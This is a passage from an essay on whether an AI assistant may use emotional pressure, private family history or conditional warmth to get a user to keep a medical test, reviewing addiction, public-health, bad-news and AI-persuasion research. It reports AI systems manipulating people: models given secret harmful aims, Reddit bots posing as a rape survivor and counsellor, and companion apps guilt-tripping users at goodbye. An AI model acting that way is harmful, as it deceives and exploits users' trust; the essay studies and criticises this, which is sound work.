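Whether the conditional message is a threat depends on what Maria is entitled to expect. Hempeler and colleagues point out that people have no moral right to be spared others' disappointment. A friend who saw less of Maria because her choices upset him might not be wronging her. *Strategies to promote treatment compliance*, an interview study with relatives of people with serious mental illness, suggests that inducements and threats are harder to tell apart when relatives apply the pressure. But conversation is the service the company provides, and other users keep it when they cancel medical appointments.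 Refusing would leave Maria worse off than that baseline, so the message is a threat.

The company wouldn't settle the matter by replying that she has no right to these conversations because it may change or close its product whenever it likes. A landlord may be free not to renew a lease, but it would still be objectionable for him to renew leases only for tenants who took their medication.

Whether the threat is also coercive depends on Maria's alternatives. She has a daughter and perhaps friends, and she could use a different assistant, so she probably has a reasonable way to refuse. A user who confides in nobody else might understandably feel they had no reasonable way to refuse. The same message could therefore be coercive for one user and merely unpleasant for another, and the company would have trouble knowing which before sending it.

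The threat is probably empty too. A clinician who says that his work with a patient is frustrating may be close to giving up, and the patient might want to know. There is no good evidence that Maria's choices tire the assistant, and it will answer her next question as usual unless its developer has made it withdraw from people who refuse. On Hempeler and colleagues' account, an empty threat can still coerce someone who has good reason to believe it, and Maria's reason would be that the assistant told her so.

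Dunn and colleagues would allow some restrictions on a person's liberty if the expected benefit were large enough. This is a weak defence of the conditional message because there is little evidence that leverage gets people to appointments.

Removing the condition would help. If the assistant wrote only that it would be disappointed, its position would be closer to that of Mika's peer support worker, although it might be claiming a feeling it doesn't have. But if it also sent reports to Maria's health insurer, she might reasonably worry about what its disappointment would lead to, as Mika did with her psychiatrist.

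Hempeler and colleagues advise staff to tell patients explicitly that they can refuse treatment with no disadvantage beyond those of going untreated. The assistant could do the same for Maria: "I think you should keep the appointment. If you decide to cancel, I'll still help you as before."

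## Does emotional pressure work, and does knowing someone's history add to it?

Most psychiatric evidence on leverage comes from surveys, which can't show whether pressure changed anyone's behaviour. Addiction researchers, however, have run randomised trials. One tested having a family use shared memories to press a drinker into treatment, a practice much like the father's-death message.

### When a family confronts a drinker

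Vernon Johnson, an Episcopal priest who had recovered from alcoholism, thought drinkers couldn't see their own condition clearly until somebody confronted them. *ARISE* (Garrett, Landau-Stanton and colleagues, 1997) describes the method named after him, the Johnson intervention. Relatives, friends and sometimes the drinker's boss meet in secret. Each works out why the drinker matters to them and what harm the drinking has done, and they rehearse how to say it. They then surprise the drinker, usually at home, and read aloud the letters they have written. Finally, they give ultimatums. A wife may say she will leave unless her husband enters treatment, or a boss may threaten to fire him.

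The letters resemble the messages about Maria's father and daughter, and the ultimatums are a harsher version of the conditional message. Because families normally use both, studies of the method can't show how much effect the memories in the letters have without the ultimatums.

Garrett and colleagues cite an early success, a 1983 study in which 54 of 60 interventions led the drinker into treatment. A 1989 study started with 24 families, but only seven confronted the drinker. Six of those seven drinkers entered treatment. The other 17 families never held the meeting, and none of their drinkers entered treatment, so the method succeeded in only a quarter of cases in that study.

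In 1999 Miller, Meyers and Tonigan published a fairer test. They recruited 130 people worried about a drinker who refused treatment, and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of counselling, lasting up to 12 hours. Psychiatric Times' *Enlisting Family Members to Address Treatment Refusal in Substance Abusers* gives the results after six months.

| Counselling | What the relative learned to do | Drinkers who entered treatment |
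|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Reward sober behaviour and offer treatment at a good moment | 64% |
| Johnson intervention | Prepare a group confrontation | 30% |
| Al-Anon facilitation | Look after themselves and accept that they can't control the drinking | 13% |

*The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) reports that the difference between the Johnson and Al-Anon groups was not statistically significant. It also reports that 70% of the Johnson group decided against holding the confrontation, almost the same share as in the 1989 study.

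Researchers have studied how often these refusals happen more carefully than why. Garrett and colleagues warn that a confrontation may end in violence, divorce or a suicide attempt, and families presumably think of this too. Jordan (2019), in *Introducing CRAFT*, calls the method hard on families. Relatives may also disagree about whether there is a problem. In one case Garrett and colleagues describe, a man wanted to confront his 25-year-old brother, who had crashed their sister's car and walked away. Several relatives weren't worried, because the brother had a full-time job and his own flat and seemed to be doing better than before.

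An assistant could confront Maria within seconds, without convincing a sceptical relative or risking a marriage. That removes a useful check, since some of the families who backed out may have been right to. The success rate among completed confrontations is also a poor guide to what an assistant would achieve, because the families who went ahead may have been the ones with good reason to think it would work, and an assistant could confront everyone.

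### Why CRAFT did better

Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) teaches relatives to make sober life more rewarding than drinking. They start by describing where, when and with whom the drinker drinks, what he feels beforehand, and what he gets out of it. Then they look for something healthier that would serve the same purpose. They spend time with him when he is sober, withdraw when he drinks, and stop protecting him from consequences such as late fees on unpaid bills. The counsellor also helps them plan what to do if he becomes violent. When things are going better, they invite him to try treatment.

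Robert Meyers, who developed CRAFT, gives examples of the wording in White's 2015 interview with him, *The Power of Families to Influence Addiction Recovery*. A wife whose husband comes home drunk might say that she loves him, that it hurts to see him like this, and that they can talk in the morning. Later she might ask him to visit her therapist once, adding, "You don't have to do anything you don't want to do".

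This approach is gentler than a surprise meeting, but it still involves pressure. A wife who says that her husband's drinking hurts her is making an emotional appeal, and the couple's outing may depend on his staying sober. According to Psychiatric Times, whether to tell the drinker the reason for the new behaviour depends on the relative and the circumstances. So the trial does not show that people respond best when nobody tries to influence them, or when all the influence is open.

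CRAFT also depends heavily on private history. The relative uses it to understand why the person drinks and to choose when to speak, not to accuse them. An assistant could similarly check its notes for what makes hospital visits hard for Maria, then offer to find a morning appointment or a friend to go with her. CRAFT's approach to timing doesn't justify the timed message, because it teaches relatives to wait until the drinker is sober and able to listen, while the assistant picks the day when Maria is most likely to be grieving.

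The evidence for CRAFT is weaker than the 1999 result suggests. Miller and Meyers were testing a method they had helped to create, and only 45 of the 130 participants received it. Archer, Harwood and colleagues (2020), in *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry*, reviewed 14 studies involving 691 relatives. When they combined the randomised trials, CRAFT was about twice as effective as the alternatives at getting people into treatment. But across all the studies, the share who entered treatment ranged from 12.5% to 86% and was lowest among gamblers. They rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak.

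Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, tried a shorter version in 18 ordinary Danish clinics. After three months, 29% of relatives who had attended CRAFT sessions said the drinker had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those who had received only a self-help book about CRAFT. The difference was not statistically significant, and 40% of the 249 relatives did not respond to the follow-up. The trial didn't test confrontation, so it doesn't contradict the 1999 comparison, but it suggests that relatives elsewhere shouldn't expect a rate of 64%.

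### Confronting people with their own past

Some addiction clinics used a person's past against them much more directly. In the 1950s a French psychiatrist filmed patients while they were very drunk and showed them the film when they were sober. White and Miller review the trials that followed. In the first randomised trial, 56% of the patients made to watch themselves dropped out of treatment, compared with 10% of the control group, and everyone in the film group relapsed soon after discharge. Several later trials found no benefit from adding such films to treatment. Another study found that the films provoked strong negative emotions and particularly lowered patients' self-esteem.

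A person can respond to an unbearable reminder by avoiding whoever delivers it, even when the reminder is accurate, personal, relevant and hard to deny. The films had all these qualities, and the clinicians expected them to be persuasive as a result. Someone might expect the same of the message about the father's death. But if Maria is already avoiding the test because it frightens her, she could easily start avoiding the assistant as well.

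Heart-rending stories about other people's suffering have not done much better. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a US campaign group, arranged for bereaved relatives to tell convicted drunk drivers what they had lost. White and Miller describe a study of 6,702 offenders in which attending these talks made no difference to whether first offenders offended again. Women with earlier convictions were twice as likely to be arrested again if they had attended. Offenders in that study were not assigned at random, but White and Miller say that a later trial, in which judges assigned them at random, had similar findings. These audiences heard about harm to strangers, so they might have reacted differently to a story about their own family.

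White and Miller conclude that four decades of research produced no clinical trial in which confrontational counselling worked. Many of the trials they cite were small, and several found no difference between the groups, which is weaker evidence than a finding of harm. Some counsellors screamed at patients, shaved their heads or made them wear signs, so we can't assume the results apply to one upsetting message. In a Canadian trial with 100 offenders, confrontational group therapy made no difference overall, but those with low self-esteem reoffended more often if they had received it.

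Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel (1999), in *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*, use the phrase "turn up the pain" for treatments that make drinking more unpleasant. They point out that such treatments often fail and that many drinkers put up with a remarkable amount of suffering to keep drinking. Maria isn't addicted to cancelling appointments, so it might take less to move her. But if she is cancelling out of dread, adding to her dread might fail for much the same reason.

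Confrontation by people close to someone may have different effects. *Relatives’ Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use* describes mixed evidence. Some people with serious problems found it supportive when family or friends confronted them, especially if they expected staying sober to be hard. When the relationship lacked trust, care and respect, confrontation could make people want to rebel against the advice. Maria may trust her assistant, but she could reasonably doubt that it cares about her the way her brother does, and she might stop trusting it if it used her father's death against her.

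### Asking instead of telling

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that tries to bring out a person's own reasons for change. The counsellor asks open questions, listens, and repeats back what the person seems to mean. If a drinker says that he wants to be a good father but that drinking is his only way to relax, the counsellor helps him explore the conflict and lets him argue for change himself. The counsellor usually hopes that he will drink less, but treats his reluctance as something to understand and avoids arguing against it.

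Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, compared this supportive style with a confrontational one. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a waiting list or to an immediate two-session check-up in one of the two styles, with the same counsellors using both. Clients who received the supportive style cut their drinking by 69%, and those who received the confrontational style by 41%. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

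The researchers also listened to recordings of the sessions, because counsellors didn't always keep to their assigned style. The more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This famous result doesn't prove that confrontation caused the drinking, because counsellors may have argued most with the clients who were least willing to change, and those clients would probably have drunk more anyway.

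Confrontation itself does seem to cause resistance. In the same experiment, clients randomly assigned to the confrontational style resisted more. White and Miller also cite a study in which counsellors switched between the two styles within a session, and the same client's resistance rose and fell with the switches. It is less certain that this resistance then causes more drinking.

Motivational interviewing helps only modestly. Lundahl and colleagues combined 119 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (2010) and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. With an effect that size, the average person who receives it does better than about 59% of a comparison group, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The benefit was mostly over weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Compared with other specific treatments, its advantage was 0.09 and not statistically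 significant. These results don't justify telling a developer that gentle questions will get nearly everyone to their appointments. But gentle questions seem to work at least as well as pressing people, with less risk of driving them away.

An assistant could use the style with Maria by writing, "You've told me what happened to your father. Has that affected how you feel about this test?" This would draw on the same painful memory as the father's-death message but let Maria say what the memory means. Her answer would also show whether she is already too frightened. The question could still be manipulative if the assistant had planned every follow-up to lead her to one answer.

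### How well do fear and guilt work?

Public health campaigns have tested emotional appeals on far more people than addiction clinics have. A fear appeal describes a danger and usually recommends a way to avoid it, as when an advert shows a diseased lung and gives a helpline number.

The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined results from more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The average person who saw one was therefore more persuaded than about 61% of those who saw a milder message or none. Appeals worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. They also worked better when they recommended a single action, such as having a screening test, than when they asked for a lasting change of habits. The researchers found no circumstances in which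 fear appeals backfired.

*Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is more sceptical. They included only experiments that varied both how threatening a message was and how far it made people feel able to deal with the threat. A stronger threat reliably changed behaviour only when people felt able to deal with it. The researchers warn that frightened people who feel unable to cope may become defensive and deny the danger. The two reviews differ over how often fear fails, but both found that it works better when the message offers people something useful to do.

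Maria's decision in some ways suits a fear appeal, since keeping one appointment is a single action within her power. But the message about her father's death leaves out what would make the fear useful, which is that the test could lead to treatment he never had. It tells her that she is doing what he did and that she knows how it ended. Someone who already suspects she is doomed could take that as confirmation. The plain advice is less frightening, but it does say that treatment could prevent a heart attack.

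Guilt has a smaller effect, which Peng, Huang and colleagues put at 0.19 standard deviations on average in *When guilt works* (2023). Daniel O'Keefe's earlier meta-analysis found that more explicit guilt appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less than subtler ones did. O'Keefe suggests that people resent an obvious attempt and push back. The daughter message is a very explicit guilt appeal, since it tells Maria outright that she is choosing to hurt her daughter.

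These averages come mainly from messages that strangers wrote for large audiences, and such messages can't mention each reader's own father. A personal memory might frighten Maria more than a poster would, and so persuade her more. It might also make her angrier, because she would know that the assistant had chosen it for her. We can't tell from reviews of mass campaigns which effect would be larger.

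### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it did not do significantly better than humans.

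This result does not show that personal data makes AI much more persuasive, though news reports often said it did. GPT-4 clearly beat people when it had personal data and did not clearly beat them without it, but the two versions of GPT-4 may not have differed much from each other. People given the same facts about their opponents also gained no clear benefit, so simply having the data was not what helped GPT-4.

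*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is a much larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of more than 700 political issues. Personalising the argument increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its replies with facts and evidence, increased persuasion far more. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A more persuasive assistant might therefore give Maria less accurate information.

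### Hidden aims in personal advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on everyday advice, which is closer to the subject of heart tests than political opinions are. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose a practical question about health, money, relationships, privacy or work, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

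For most participants, the researchers had secretly given the model an aim. A harmful aim might be to make the user more dependent on the AI, get them to spend money or normalise overwork. A prosocial aim might be to encourage them to seek support from other people, consider cheaper options or rest. Some models also received the participant's answers to a questionnaire about their background, values and personality. The table shows how far beliefs moved, on average, in the direction of the hidden aim.

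| Hidden aim | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Prosocial | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |

The harmful aims moved people, but the prosocial aims produced only small negative shifts that could easily be due to chance. Personal data made no significant difference in either case, but with about 170 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, under a harmful aim, personal data might have increased the effect by as much as five points or reduced it by as much as four.

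Shen and colleagues suggest that AI moved people toward bad choices but not good ones because participants often already agreed with the prosocial statements and couldn't move much further toward them. The prosocial models were also instructed to support users' autonomy, for example by presenting several points of view. They weren't pressing people hard for their own good, so the experiment didn't test an equivalent of the father's-death message. Maria disagrees with her assistant, so a forceful message might well change her mind, and these results don't show that a good aim would prevent that.

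The researchers also asked four AI models to predict each person's change of belief from the conversation, and the predictions were moderately accurate, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Adding the person's background and personality scores clearly helped only one model. So an assistant given this kind of profile may be no better at predicting who will give in than one without it.

### A profile is not a private history

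The results on personal data seem to conflict partly because the experiments made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues compared AI with people, while the other two experiments compared AI that had personal data with AI that didn't. The samples also differed enormously in size, so Hackenburg and colleagues could detect an effect too small to detect among 900 people. All three experiments used models that companies have since replaced, which matters because writing a persuasive personal message takes skill as well as data.

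For Maria's case, the kind of data matters more than any of this. A model that knows only that she is a conscientious 52-year-old woman can guess what might appeal to her. If it also knows that her father died of heart disease at 55, it has a medical reason to give her and the example most likely to frighten her. We can infer little about the effect of either from the small effect of demographic data on opinions about tax policy.

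Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. For some comments, another AI model first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, without their knowledge. A draft of the results reported that people credited these personalised comments with changing their minds 18% of the time, compared with 17% for AI comments that used no personal information and about 3% for ordinary human commenters.

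The comparison with humans is shaky, because nobody assigned discussions to human commenters at random, and the AI accounts sometimes invented relevant experience. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. Comparing the two kinds of AI comment is more useful, and again suggests that personal data adds little. But the system reduced each person's history to a handful of traits, such as approximate age, before it wrote anything, so the persuading model had no information about what had happened to them.

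When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Users objected to talking to machines that posed as people, and to having their old posts searched for clues about how to persuade them. Many had come to the forum to have their minds changed, so they can't have objected to persuasion itself. Maria knows she is talking to an AI, but she could still object if it had searched months of her conversations for something that would persuade her.

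### Guilt at the moment of goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, already put emotional pressure on people who have grown attached to them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent on six popular apps. In more than a third of cases, the app answered with a tactic that might keep the user talking. These replies expressed hurt that the user was leaving, hinted at something they would miss, or were written as though the app could physically hold them back. One app, designed to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a company can build a companion that lets people leave.

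The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with about 3,300 adults. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative reply sent up to 14 times as many messages as those who received a neutral one. Some kept talking because they were curious and others because they were angry, not because they were enjoying themselves more. Replies that seemed needy or controlling also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or complain about it to others.

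Message counts can mislead a company, just as attendance records can. If it looked only at the number of messages, it would conclude that guilt works very well. To judge the conditional message, it would also need to know whether Maria was still using the assistant months later.

These were goodbyes in a chat, where giving in takes a few minutes, and the pressure was for the apps' benefit. Someone who learns that a guilt trip was for her own good may be quicker to forgive it. But Maria would feel the guilt before she could know whether the assistant was right, and she would have only its word that its motives were better than a companion app's.

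### What happens after the conversation?

Most of these AI experiments measured what people believed or did by the end of a conversation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may not lead to action. They also avoided high-stakes questions, and suggest that future studies examine repeated conversations, memory and the growth of trust. A questionnaire completed ten minutes earlier is a poor substitute for what a person has confided over several months.

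Lasting harm could show up in Maria's wellbeing, her trust, or what she is willing to tell the assistant next time. Breda and colleagues found that assistants give better medical advice when they get more information about symptoms. If Maria learns that the assistant may later use anything she says about her family to persuade her, she may say less. She might then keep this appointment but, a year later, not mention a pain in her chest. An experiment that ended with the appointment would record the message as a success and miss the later harm.

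The earlier calculation of when pressing is worthwhile depends heavily on these missing figures. It assumed that pressure would change the decisions of an extra 20% of people, and it counted the loss of trust as 0.1 for everyone the assistant pressed. Nothing in the research on fear, guilt or AI supports a figure as high as 20% for people who have already heard good plain advice. If the true figure were 5% and the other invented numbers stayed the same, pressing would do more harm than good even if the assistant were always right. If the loss of trust were close to zero, pressing could still be worthwhile at 5%.

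A company could measure both figures by recruiting users who agree to receive different styles of health reminder. It would randomly assign them to receive plain advice, relevant family history, or an open question about why they cancelled. It would then record who attended and, over the following year, compare how the groups felt about the assistant and how much they still confided in it. Including the message about the father's death would be harder to justify, because the researchers would have to frighten grieving people to measure the harm.

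## How do clinicians tell people what they may not want to hear?

Even the family-history message could upset Maria, although it only states a risk. Doctors face the same problem whenever they have to give a patient a bad test result. They can't make the news painless, but they can choose how to deliver it, and many learn a protocol for doing so.

The best-known protocol for giving bad news is in *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000). *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) reports that it is still the most frequently accessed article in its journal. Between 1950 and 1970, most doctors thought it inhumane to tell patients they had cancer. But in a survey published in 1982, 96% of 1,251 Americans said they would want to be told if they had cancer, and 85% said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had left if the outlook was grave. Baile and colleagues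 warn that telling patients the truth carelessly can upset them as much as lying to them.

They define bad news as information that seriously worsens a person's view of their future. How bad it is therefore depends on what the person expected. A patient who thinks she has strained her back will be shocked to hear that her cancer has returned, while another may have suspected it for weeks. Similarly, Maria may never have connected her father's illness with her own heart, or she may have thought about it every day since he died.

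### The six steps of SPIKES

SPIKES takes its name from its steps, which are setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotions, and strategy and summary.

To prepare the setting, the doctor rehearses the conversation, finds a private room, silences their pager and sits down. The patient chooses whether to have a relative there. These preparations protect the patient's privacy and give them time to react.

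**Perception.** Before explaining anything, the doctor asks what the patient already believes, with a question such as "What is your understanding of the reasons we did the MRI?" The answer may reveal a misunderstanding or an unrealistic hope, and it helps the doctor fit the explanation to the patient.

**Invitation.** The doctor asks how much the patient wants to know. Some people want every detail, and others want a rough outline and more time on the treatment plan. Baile and colleagues regard avoiding information as a valid way to cope, and one that may become more common as an illness gets worse. If a patient doesn't want the details, the doctor offers to answer questions later or to talk to a relative or friend.

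Asking permission protects the patient's control over what they learn only if the doctor is prepared to hear no. Otherwise it just warns the patient that news is coming. Baile and colleagues suggest raising the subject when ordering a test. Nobody knows the result then, so the question can't give it away. Asked later, the question may itself be a hint, because few doctors would put it so carefully to someone whose scan was clear.

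**Knowledge.** To help the patient take in bad news, the doctor warns that it is coming, gives it in plain words and small pieces, and checks that the patient has understood. Baile and colleagues advise against excessive bluntness, such as telling a patient that she has very bad cancer and will die unless she gets treatment immediately. They say this is likely to leave her isolated and later angry with the messenger. The message about the father's death is similarly blunt.

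The doctor notices signs of emotion in the patient, identifies the feeling, works out the reason for it, and shows the patient that they understand. In one example, a doctor tells a woman that her chemotherapy doesn't seem to be working and that the tumour has grown. She says she has been afraid of this, and cries. He moves his chair closer, offers her a tissue, and waits. Then he says, "I wish the news were better," and doesn't use her fear to argue for another drug.

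Baile and colleagues think it is hard to discuss anything else until the emotion has eased, so the doctor keeps responding to it until the patient is calmer. This protects the patient from having to make decisions while overwhelmed. In the father's-death and daughter messages, the assistant instead stirs up grief or guilt to get a decision while the feeling is strong. When Baile and colleagues surveyed people at a cancer conference, 52% expected responding to emotion to be the hardest step.

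The doctor's sympathy could also be a technique for getting agreement. One of the stated goals of SPIKES is to get the patient to collaborate on a plan, and people who feel understood are probably more likely to agree to one. The best way to check whether the doctor's kindness depends on the patient's agreement is to see whether the doctor is just as kind after she refuses. The conditional message fails this check because the assistant offers its warmth only if Maria goes.

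In the **strategy and summary** step, the doctor asks whether the patient is ready to discuss what comes next, then presents the options and decides with the patient. The doctor also checks what the patient has understood, because patients tend to overestimate what a treatment can do. This step keeps patients from going home with frightening news and no idea what to do about it.

### Do patients benefit?

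Baile and colleagues admitted that they had not derived SPIKES entirely from data, and that nobody yet knew whether patients would find it useful. Researchers have since learned much more about clinicians than about patients. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the SPIKES model to break bad news*, Mahendiran, Yeung and colleagues reviewed 37 publications and found that people trained in SPIKES were more satisfied, knew more and performed better in assessments. They called for research on what happens to patients.

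Cochrane's *Do courses aimed at improving the way healthcare professionals communicate* is a 2018 review of 17 randomised trials of communication training in cancer care. Such training, of which SPIKES is only one kind, probably made clinicians a little more empathetic, by 0.18 standard deviations. It probably did not make them better at drawing out patients' concerns, which is much of the purpose of asking before telling. The reviewers found no evidence that it improved patients' health or satisfaction.

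Some individual trials are more encouraging. Stovall (2015), in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*, describes a Japanese experiment that randomly assigned 30 cancer doctors to either a two-day workshop or no training. Patients of the trained doctors were less depressed and trusted their doctors more, but they were no less anxious and no more satisfied. Critics pointed out that the trial included patients who weren't about to get bad news. Most of the invited doctors had also declined to take part, so the volunteers may have been unusually keen to improve.

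In another trial, trainees practised end-of-life conversations in simulations. *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, an interview with Dr Curtis, one of the researchers, reports that the trainees learned new skills. Patients overall did not rate the conversations better, though the sickest did. Patients' depressive symptoms rose slightly, most noticeably among those who saw first-year doctors. Perhaps beginners used the techniques clumsily, or perhaps franker conversations made people sadder without making them worse off. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that an assistant will do no harm just because it follows the steps.

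The gap is just as wide in emergency medicine. Johnson, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding delivery of bad news in the emergency department*, found 156 publications, most of them focused on clinicians, and no studies of long-term outcomes.

Surveys show that patients care how they hear bad news. For *Breaking Bad News* (2026), Igde, Oskay-Özcelik and colleagues surveyed 249 women in Berlin with gynaecological or breast cancer. About 68% were satisfied with their doctor's competence, but only 38% with the doctor's empathy. Among women who were unhappy with the conversation, 55% said it had weakened their relationship with the doctor. Some of them may have already disliked the doctor, but the finding fits the concern that Maria could stop confiding in an assistant that handles her father's death badly.

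Preferences also vary by culture. Igde and colleagues cite a review in which Asian patients were more likely than Western ones to want relatives present. McCollom and Tsang list versions of the protocol for different countries, and note that some patients prefer to hear news through someone they trust. A company with users worldwide can't write one script that suits everyone, and guessing preferences from nationality would often be wrong. Asking people what they prefer is better, though they don't always welcome it. In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, some patients had doubts about the invitation step, and some worried that a strict protocol would put distance between doctor and patient.

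### May a doctor hold back painful news?

Therapeutic privilege is the practice of withholding relevant medical information because the doctor believes disclosing it would harm the patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) rejected it in June 2006, as O'Reilly (2006) reported in *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*. Under the AMA's current code, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is "ethically unacceptable" except in emergencies when the patient can't make an informed decision. The doctor must then disclose the information once the emergency is over.

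British doctors have slightly more room to withhold information. Their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), accepts that doing so may be appropriate in very exceptional circumstances, if sharing the information would cause serious harm. The GMC's *Decision making and consent* specifies that serious harm means more than the patient becoming upset or refusing treatment. Doctors may also delay sharing information, but they must tell the patient that there is more to discuss, and record what they have held back, why, and when they can share it.

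An assistant can face this choice even when nobody has ordered a test. Suppose Maria once pasted in a very high cholesterol result. From that and her father's early death, the assistant infers that she may have an inherited condition, which her daughter could also have. Maria has asked only for help with cancelling. If the assistant says nothing because the idea would distress her, it is exercising therapeutic privilege on grounds that both codes reject. Maria also wouldn't know it had done so, because she has no record to read and nobody to ask for the reasons.

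However, the codes deal mainly with what doctors know, and the assistant has only a guess built from notes that may be wrong. Presenting that guess as a diagnosis would be cruel. The assistant could instead say that early heart disease sometimes runs in families and that the clinic can check whether this applies to hers. Uncertainty isn't a good reason for silence when the information bears on a decision she is about to make. If the assistant inferred from her late-night messages that her marriage was failing, it would have no comparable reason to bring that up, because it has no bearing on the heart test.

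### The right not to know

People may also refuse information about their own health. Ethicists call this the right not to know. *Should you mention death when the risk is small*, from Medical Protection, an organisation that advises doctors, says a doctor should try to find out why a patient doesn't want details, and respect the wish if the patient insists. The patient still needs to know enough to consent to any test or treatment on offer. MDDUS's *Decision time*, which explains earlier GMC guidance, says doctors should not force information on people.

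The same silence can therefore be wrong or respectful, depending on who chose it. An assistant that keeps its inference to itself is following Maria's wishes if she has said that she would rather not know about an illness in advance, but not if it has merely decided that she couldn't cope.

This right is hard to use when the assistant infers something Maria didn't ask about, because she can't refuse information she doesn't know exists. A specific offer, such as asking whether she wants to know if her daughter could have inherited a heart condition, already tells her most of the news. A vague offer is hardly better, since few people could read "I've noticed something about your health, do you want to hear it?" and calmly say no.

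Clinicians can avoid this by asking early and in general terms. The AMA's *Opinion 8.082* (2011) encouraged doctors to find out patients' preferences before the information becomes available. An assistant could do this when Maria first talks about her health, by asking whether she would want it to mention risks she hasn't asked about. It would need to check again from time to time, because people change their minds when a question is no longer hypothetical.

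If the condition is inherited, Maria's wish not to know could leave her daughter unaware of a treatable risk. That is a reason to tell Maria that relatives might benefit from a check-up. It isn't a paternalistic reason, since it concerns someone else's good, but it still wouldn't justify frightening Maria.

### A conversation with Maria

Here is how the six steps might look when Maria asks the assistant to write to the clinic and cancel.

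The assistant says it can do that, and asks whether Maria has a few minutes to talk about the test first or would rather just have the message. She says she has a few minutes, so it asks what the clinic told her the test was for. Maria says they want another look at something, that it's probably nothing, and that she is sick of hospitals.

The assistant writes, "Something in your family history affects your own risk. Would you like me to explain, or shall I leave it?"

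"I know what you're going to say," she answers. "I don't want to talk about Dad today."

"All right, I'll leave it. I do think you should keep the appointment, because the test could find a problem while it's still treatable. I can't tell you how likely that is, but the clinic can."

Maria says she can't face another two weeks of waiting for a result. "That sounds like a miserable two weeks," the assistant replies. "What was the worst part last time?" She says she jumped whenever the phone rang.

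The assistant asks Maria whether she wants to think about ways to make the wait easier. When she says yes, it offers to draft a message asking the clinic how soon it could have the result and whether someone could call at a fixed time. It adds, "Or I can write the cancellation now, if you'd prefer." Maria asks for both drafts and says she'll decide tonight, so the assistant writes both.

The assistant's question about family history already reminds her of her father, and no wording could entirely avoid that. But the question also tells her that she would be refusing information about her own risk, so her refusal is reasonably well informed. Once the assistant has accepted her refusal, it shouldn't slip the same point into its next reply as a general remark about heart disease in families. If she had said yes, it could have sent the family-history message.

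Maria may still cancel without understanding how much her father's illness matters, so someone who favours more pressure might say that the assistant gave up its best argument too easily. But she knows she can ask for the explanation, and she has told the assistant that the phone calls are putting her off. The assistant can do something about those, and it would not have learned about them if it had sent the message about her father's death.

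### What a text assistant cannot do

The assistant can't arrange the setting. Maria might be at work or on a bus when she reads its question, and it will know only if she says so. It also can't see her face, so if she stops typing, it can't tell whether she is crying or busy with something else. McCollom and Tsang point out that clinicians lose some of these cues even on a video call, and nearly all of them are missing from a text conversation.

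The assistant also can't sit with her afterwards, hold her hand or see how she is the next day, so before it explains anything serious, it should ask whether someone can be with her. It can offer the follow-up conversation the women in Berlin wanted, even at three in the morning, when no doctor would.

People will probably use assistants for this anyway. McCollom and Tsang note that patients sometimes receive results through their electronic health records before seeing a doctor, and a worried patient can paste them into a chatbot.

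In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), Amelung, Bean and colleagues had two experts rate 12 conversations in which people acted out a medical problem with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The chatbots were generally polite but rarely asked questions. One user, playing a 26-year-old new mother, said she was exhausted and got out of breath easily. Without asking her anything, the chatbot answered that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. Chatbots sometimes said they were sorry to hear about the initial complaint, but then raised alarming possibilities without any sympathy. Twelve conversations with old models can't show how current assistants behave, but developers could easily check for the same faults.

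Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested a voice assistant on 55 older patients in a hospital emergency department. The assistant asked what mattered to them, including what would be most important if time became short, and was not supposed to give any medical news. Forty-nine patients completed the conversation. Patients rated how well it heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.49 for their doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the two were equally good.

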